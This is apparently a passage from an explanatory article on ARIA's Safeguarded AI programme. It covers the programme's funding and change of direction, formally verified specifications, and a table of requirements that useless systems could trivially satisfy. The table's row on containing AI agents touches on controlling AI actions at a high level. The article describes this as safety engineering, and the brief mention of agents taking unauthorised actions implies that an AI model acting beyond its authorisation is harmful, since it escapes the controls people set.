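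The programme has since changed direction. In November 2025, ARIA said it had stopped selecting a team to develop the machine-learning capabilities the programme would need, because several frontier models in a row had improved so fast that it expected many of these capabilities to appear soon without its help (ARIA, 2025). In 2026, Nora Ammann took over from David "davidad" Dalrymple as programme director, and the programme concentrated on tools and their use. ARIA expected to start with cybersecurity and microelectronics. If AI systems do become good at finding proofs, writing adequate specifications will take up a larger share of the remaining work.

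ARIA is now backing eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are correct. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The funding pays for tests of the idea and is not yet evidence that it works. ARIA also lists grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trial design as possible domains. For several of these areas, the table gives an obvious requirement and a useless system that would meet it. The requirements are illustrations, not the programme's own specifications.

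| Area | Obvious requirement | Useless system that meets it | Requirement that excludes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure software | No memory errors | A program that exits at once | The program gives the same results as the one it replaces |
| Containing AI agents | No unauthorised actions | A gate that blocks every action | The agent can complete a stated set of tasks |
| Grid balancing | Supply equals demand | A grid with every customer disconnected | Customers receive power except in defined emergencies |
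| Supply chains | Stock never exceeds storage space | A company that orders nothing | The company fills a stated share of orders on time |
| Clinical trials | Few false claims that a drug works | A trial that never declares success | The trial has a stated chance of detecting a real benefit |

Software is a promising place to start because an existing program often shows what the new one should do. In one example from Dalrymple and colleagues, an AI translates a program from C to Rust. The translation must be equivalent to the original and free of specified kinds of security vulnerability. A program that does nothing fails the equivalence requirement. However, exactly copying the original's behaviour would also copy any vulnerability in it. The example therefore requires equivalence only for the relevant parts of the program's state, and somebody has to decide which parts are relevant.

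Even software needs a world model if an attacker can reach the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. A proof about a program assumes that a value in memory stays the same until the program changes it, which is false if an attacker can flip bits in the memory chips.

Demonstrations for physical systems exist on a small scale and in simulation. The emergency-braking study by Akinwande and colleagues has all three components. Its world model includes the image generator, and its specification is two-sided.
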